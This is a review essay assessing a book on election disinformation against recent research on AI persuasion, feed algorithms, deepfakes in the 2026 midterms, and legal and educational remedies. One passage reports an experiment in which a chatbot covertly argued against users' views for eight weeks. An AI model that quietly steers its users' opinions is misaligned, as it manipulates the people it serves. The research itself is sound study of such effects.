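Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised its average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But telling models to rely on facts and evidence also made some of them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.

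But when the researchers told a model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the claims persuaded people. If that holds outside the experiment, an honest campaign could benefit from AI about as much as a dishonest one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length. When they contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The share of false claims participants read had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

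Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people and found that AI raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior, so a shift on an opinion scale isn't a reliable basis for estimating how many votes changed.

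These studies also guaranteed that a persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that guarantee. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups, and in one group the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

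Opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations, very little compared with the normal spread of views. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical vote for a $1,500 monthly payment, the estimated shift was 1 percentage point in the first group, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and 21 points in the second.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested questions about money. When it did raise the topic, its passing remarks had little effect. Users whose habits gave it more opportunities heard more of the argument but changed their views no more than others did. Its users also rated it slightly more biased than an unmodified chatbot and were less willing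 to keep using it.

This suggests that distributing disinformation, which Kamarck and West attribute to bots and algorithms, is harder than producing it. The comparison is imperfect, because a chatbot responds only when someone asks a suitable question, while people can take in a fake image in a second. Velez and colleagues expected even smaller effects in a prominent election, but noted that a small effect could matter in a close race.

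### What ranking software does to opinions

Some evidence supports the claim that algorithms spread unreliable material. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites audits that found X amplifying low-credibility content. Two experiments on X studied how its ranking affects users' opinions.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment with a browser extension that reordered people's feeds. During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. After three days of normal use, the extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down some feeds and added more of them to others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

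People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the national trend in polarization. Those are large changes for one week, although both estimates were only just distinguishable from zero.

Their engagement data fit Kamarck's account less well. Political posts drew more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This suggests that outrage doesn't always draw more reactions, but it doesn't refute her claim that the most horrifying stories travel fastest, because hostile posts aren't necessarily horrifying.

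In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. They randomly assigned users to one or the other for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 finished the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to switch to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 7.4 points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

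Switching the algorithm off had no such effect, probably because it had already led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect when researchers turned the algorithm off during the 2020 election. On X, switching the algorithm on or off didn't change party loyalty or hostility toward the other side.

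So feeds can move some opinions by a few points, as Kamarck and West's account requires. But neither experiment shows how much of the effect came from disinformation, because neither isolated false posts. The first counted angry posts as hostile even if they were accurate, and the second compared whole feeds.

### AI fakes in the 2026 midterms

Two years later, fakes were as common as Kamarck and West had feared. By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, over 2,700 times the 2024 figure. It called this "almost certainly" too low. Xinhua describes one ad that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

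The total measures campaigns' use of AI, which can include honest advertisements and obvious jokes as well as deception. Paid advertising also doesn't need the bots Kamarck and West describe, because the advertiser pays to reach an audience.

An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 comes closer to the book's idea of an organized network. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, some of which published them. The operatives used AI to write the stories but reached readers through real editors rather than bots.

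Ahmed works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, which published a brief in August that found AI both fights and fuels election disinformation. Popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, such as claims of rigged voting machines. But most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated it themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a recording is real may therefore get no useful answer, which helps both people who forge recordings and politicians who dismiss real, incriminating ones as AI-generated.

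Disinformation can also do harm without changing a vote. Larry Norden, who co-wrote the brief, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, including AI-supported conspiracy theories.

The early verdict is that the advertisements failed to sway voters. After the election, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists, whose party had just suffered heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas.

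Talarico won despite a great many fakes, but he might have won by more without them. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) report on a meeting of researchers held days before the vote and say that fundamental questions remain about AI's effectiveness. Answering them would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see a particular fake, which can't be done with advertising totals or election results.

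## Would the book's remedies work?

Some of Kamarck and West's remedies would probably help, but mostly only modestly. Trials have found benefits from teaching people to judge what they read and from explaining how elections work. Real-name registration worked poorly in the country that tried it most seriously. Courts still allow lawsuits over fraud and defamation but have blocked several newer laws against false or faked political material. Since 2024, large platforms and the U.S. government have mostly moved away from what the book recommends.

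| Who would act | What Kamarck and West propose |
|---|---|
| Citizens | Use common sense, stop forwarding doubtful stories, learn digital literacy |
| Officials | Publish accurate voting information, work through trusted local people |
| Platforms | Moderate content, register users' real names, accept audits of their algorithms |
| Governments | Cut off the profits, fine offenders, enforce fraud and defamation law, hire digitally skilled prosecutors, negotiate international agreements |

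### Teaching people to judge what they read

Kamarck and West call educating the public "the best way to fight disinformation" (p. 127). At the book's launch at the Brookings Institution, someone from the Australian embassy asked how well digital literacy programs work. Kamarck replied, "We don't know that yet," explaining that the programs were too new and the technology kept outpacing them.

She was too cautious, since researchers had already run several trials. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) showed people Facebook's short list of tips for spotting false news, then asked them to rate headlines. In the United States, the tips widened the gap between ratings of mainstream and false headlines by 26.5%. The gain was 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India, but a mostly rural Indian sample showed no improvement.

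At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kat Duffy recommended prebunking, or warning people about manipulative material before they see it. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tried this with short videos that ran as YouTube advertisements. In a quiz usually taken within a day of watching, viewers were about 5% better at recognizing a manipulation technique. The quiz didn't measure whether they later believed or shared fewer false stories.

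Longer courses look more promising. In the Indian state of Bihar, Badrinathan (2021) gave people a one-hour lesson before an election and found no overall improvement. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested a four-month classroom course in the same state with 13,500 students from 583 villages. Students who were offered the course got better at telling true health claims from false ones. Four months later they were still better at this, and they were also better at judging political claims. Their parents improved too, which is encouraging for West, who wants adults to learn these skills. But reading a short book is probably closer to the one-hour lesson than to the four-month course.

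Kamarck's advice to stop and think before forwarding a story also has some support. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 people and found that prompting them to consider accuracy cut their intention to share false headlines by about 10%. The heaviest sharers may be harder to reach. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) studied more than 660,000 registered voters on Twitter during the 2020 election and found that 0.3% of them shared 80% of the fake news. A reminder about accuracy also won't do much for people who already know a story is false.

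### Damar Hamlin and the limits of common sense

Kamarck told one of her favorite stories from the book at both events. In her version, Buffalo Bills safety Damar Hamlin went into cardiac arrest after a blow to the chest in January 2022. The anti-vaccine film *Died Suddenly* then featured him among young people supposedly killed by COVID-19 vaccines. When he returned to the field that September, the film's producer said he was a body double. Kamarck asked how a lookalike could play in the NFL without anyone noticing.

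Kamarck was right that Hamlin was alive, but her chronology is impossible. The film was released on November 21, 2022, six weeks before he collapsed on January 2, 2023, so it can't have featured him. The rumor that a double had replaced him spread later that January, after he watched a playoff game from a stadium suite with his face covered. Kamarck's question would not have helped then, because the supposed double wasn't playing football, and Hamlin didn't play in another regular-season game until October 2023.

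The film did include footage of another athlete who survived, the college basketball player Keyontae Johnson. He collapsed in December 2020, before COVID-19 vaccines were available to the public. Looking up the date would expose the error, but common sense wouldn't, because a young athlete could plausibly collapse after a vaccination.

Plausibility also depends on what someone already believes, as in Kamarck's argument about Pizzagate. Judging stories by their plausibility can also lead people to reject true ones, such as the Ku Klux Klan's rule against sewing one's own robes, which sounds like a joke.

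Looking things up takes skill as well. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) found that people encouraged to search online about a false article became 19% more likely to rate it true. Searches sometimes led them to unreliable sites that supported the claim. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) had better results when they taught students to check a page as fact-checkers do, by leaving it to see what other sources say about it. In their study of 499 high school students, those who took six lessons improved more than those who had ordinary classes.

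The news literacy courses Kamarck described at the launch teach something similar. Students check whether a story's sources are real people and whether the newspaper exists. This is better advice than relying on common sense alone, and it should stay useful longer than tips for spotting fakes by eye. Nicol Turner Lee said on the Brookings Institution podcast that counting fingers used to expose AI images, but fakes had become harder to recognize. Kamarck said a picture of the Princess of Wales had shown her with seven fingers, but news agencies withdrew that photo in March 2024 because of signs of editing around her daughter's sleeve.

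### Accurate information from officials

Kamarck's other example, the "bamboo ballots", shows how specific knowledge can help. After the 2020 election, a conspiracy theory held that someone had printed 40,000 ballots in China, marked them for Joe Biden and sent them to Phoenix. Investigators looked for bamboo in the paper. Kamarck called her reply common sense, but much of it relied on knowing how elections work: a ballot lists many local offices, officials track who has custody of the ballots, and both parties have representatives at the count.

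Few voters know this, so she praised the officials who were explaining it. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, organized tours of voting centers and ran 24-hour video of ballot-counting sites. Michigan's secretary of state reposted a false claim about voting requirements with "false" stamped on it in big red letters.

Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this approach in the United States and Brazil. Telling people in advance how officials protect elections increased confidence in the results and reduced belief in fraud.

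The approach relies on honest officials. A woman at the book's launch pointed out that some secretaries of state had denied the 2020 result. Kamarck said there were only about six, mostly in heavily Republican states that didn't decide the election. That is somewhat reassuring about who becomes president, but voters in those states still need accurate information. When people distrust officials, local messengers can help, as preachers did with COVID-19 vaccines.

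### Real-name registration

Kamarck wants platforms to link each account to an identified person. She argued that the police should be able to find someone who posts a threat against a member of Congress, and that victims can't sue a person they can't identify. An academic librarian objected on privacy and security grounds and also thought the idea unrealistic. A whistleblower or someone hiding from an abusive partner may have good reasons not to give a platform their name.

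South Korea's experience supports the librarian. From 2007, the law required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted, although users could still display a nickname. The country's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13% of the total in the first year. In 2011, hackers stole personal data on about 35 million users of two services, Nate and Cyworld. The law encouraged sites to collect such data, though it wasn't the only reason these companies held so much.

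South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in 2012. The judges found no meaningful reduction in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. In 2021 the court also struck down a narrower rule for comments on news sites during election campaigns.

A similar law would probably fail in the United States. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A platform could still adopt the rule because, as Duffy explained, the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. But Facebook already asks people to use their everyday names, and the Springfield pet rumor started in local Facebook groups. J.D. Vance and Donald Trump then repeated it under their own names.

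West said investigators can often trace a rumor to its source, and courts can order a platform to reveal who runs an account when a plaintiff has a serious case. These narrower methods give victims much of what Kamarck wants without requiring everyone else to register.

### What the law can punish

West said at the launch that "we have the laws to do it," referring to libel, defamation and consumer fraud, but he thought prosecutors' offices lacked the skills to investigate digital crime. Kamarck agreed there was little need for new AI-specific laws, but she also praised Minnesota for introducing fines for deepfakes.

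American law protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court sided with a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Fraud and defamation remain punishable because they cause particular kinds of harm. A victim of fraud, for example, must have relied on the lie.

Stras (2026) applied this distinction in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* to a law much like those the book's readers might want. Minnesota bans knowingly false statements made within 60 days of an election and intended to stop people from voting. The Alliance, an election-integrity group, argues that the state constitution bars felons from voting until they complete their sentences, including supervised release. But a state statute lets them vote once they leave prison.

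The federal appeals court ordered an injunction protecting the group in August 2026. The law didn't require anyone to have acted on the false statement, so the judges wouldn't treat it as a fraud law. They also thought the state had a less restrictive option, since it had contact details for every felon under supervision and could have called, texted or emailed them about their rights. Kamarck praised officials in Michigan and Arizona for doing something similar.

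The ruling is preliminary and protects only the Alliance and its members. It also concerns a real legal dispute, so a law against giving voters a fake election date might do better. But prosecutions under older laws can fail even in a case like that. Douglass Mackey posted images in 2016 telling Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him of conspiring against people's voting rights, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he joined a conspiracy.

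West is right that existing law covers some of the worst cases. Fraud law can apply to someone who sells a fake cure, and the judgments against Alex Jones, which Kamarck treats as a model, were for defamation. But much of what the book calls disinformation is legal. It is harder to use either kind of law against the Springfield rumor, which accused a whole community, or against someone who lies about vaccines but sells nothing.

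### Minnesota's deepfake law

Minnesota's election deepfake law applies to very realistic fakes shared without the depicted person's consent and with the intent to hurt a candidate or influence an election. The sharer must know, or have good reason to know, that the material is fake. The original law covered the 90 days before an election. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a later amendment extended it to other periods and required candidates who break the law to forfeit their nomination or office.

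Kamarck said people in Minnesota could be fined $10,000 for putting someone's head on a nude body. She may have confused two provisions of a 2023 act, one on sexual deepfakes and the other on election deepfakes. A bill from the Minnesota House of Representatives (2024) lists a maximum fine of $10,000 in the election provision, for people who offend again within five years.

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, challenged the election law in 2024 along with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had voted for it in 2023. Kohls had made a video that used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice, and Franson had shared it without its parody label. In February 2026 an appeals court refused to block the law while the case continues. It held that Kohls's labelled parodies weren't deepfakes under the law and that Franson had waited too long to sue.

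According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, one of the state's expert witnesses on deepfakes submitted a declaration containing fake references generated by ChatGPT. The judge excluded the declaration.

X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, has also sued. In December 2025 a judge rejected its argument based on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, but didn't rule on the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The state has since asked the court to dismiss X's revised complaint, Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports. The law seems to remain in force, and no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional.

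Similar laws have fared worse in court. A judge struck down a California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). In September 2026, a federal judge in Montana ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking that state's law on election deepfakes, Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

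Sexual deepfakes have attracted more agreement. The federal Take It Down Act (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. But banning the tools is harder. In October 2026 an appeals court suspended Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software while Musk's AI company, xAI, challenges it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

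None of these laws is much use against people overseas. Duffy pointed out that American authorities can't simply arrest the operators of foreign content farms. West wants countries to agree not to attack one another's information systems, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit weapons. Such an agreement would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a government can deny that it had anything to do with a false story.

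### Europe's 6% fines

West said on the podcast that European law lets regulators fine companies up to 6% of global revenue "if they allow disinformation to spread on their site". He has the percentage right but misdescribes the offense. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and other public interests, and to pay for annual independent audits. Regulators can fine a platform for failing in these duties, but the Act doesn't ban disinformation as such, and one false post isn't a violation by itself.

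The audits resemble Kamarck's proposal to audit algorithms, so Europe is already trying one of the book's ideas. The first fine under the act, in December 2025, was €120 million against X, far less than the "billions of dollars" West mentioned. It concerned misleading verification badges, poor records of advertisements and researchers' access to data.

### The retreat since 2024

In his post-election article for Brookings, West wrote that companies "need to get far more serious about content moderation". In January 2025, Meta announced it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. It replaced the program with community notes, which users write and rate. In September 2025, YouTube said it would give creators a way to return if it had banned them for breaking COVID-19 and election misinformation rules that it no longer enforced.

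Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) found that posts on X got about 46% fewer reposts after a community note appeared. But notes often appear after most of a post's spread has happened, so the reduction over the post's whole life was much smaller.

Cutting off advertising money has also become harder. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which helped advertisers avoid harmful content, closed in August 2024 after X sued it. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission allowed two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on condition that they didn't coordinate to withhold advertising because of a publisher's political views. Individual advertisers can still choose where to advertise, but organizing them now carries legal risk.

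The federal government has given up much of its own work against disinformation. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order against what he called federal censorship. In early 2025 his administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, halted work against election disinformation at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and closed a State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda. In the interview series *Disarmed*, Jankowicz describes this as a retreat from the fight against falsehoods.

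### Does fighting disinformation suppress dissent?

The administration's supporters see these changes as protecting free speech, and they have some evidence. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made, although its origin was still unresolved. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the Biden administration had "repeatedly pressured" the company to remove COVID-19 content, including humor and satire. In a case about such pressure that year, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

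The criticism also comes from outside the American right. Biteback Publishing's *Policing the Truth* (2026) summarizes a book by Justin Schlosberg, who argues that efforts to control information are more dangerous than disinformation itself. In his view, governments and the press increasingly decide together what people may believe, and treat reasonable skepticism as a threat to truth. Jeremy Corbyn, the former leader of Britain's Labour Party, endorsed the book.

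But opponents of this work have also used the state against people for their speech and research. In *How the 'Censorship-Industrial Complex' Narrative Went From Fringe to Trump Policy*, Hendrix (2026) discusses lawsuits, investigations and visa restrictions aimed at researchers and civil society groups. Masnick and Beadon of the technology blog Techdirt covered the dismissal of one such lawsuit in July 2026, writing in the headline that the suit had already succeeded "at actual censorship".

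The critics' argument is strongest against proposals that let officials or companies decide what people may say. Removing posts can silence someone who turns out to be right, and real-name registration can discourage people from speaking at all. Kamarck and West's definition offers little protection against these harms because it can't be used to settle disputed facts. The argument is much weaker against news literacy lessons or a live video of a ballot count, which leave everyone free to disagree.
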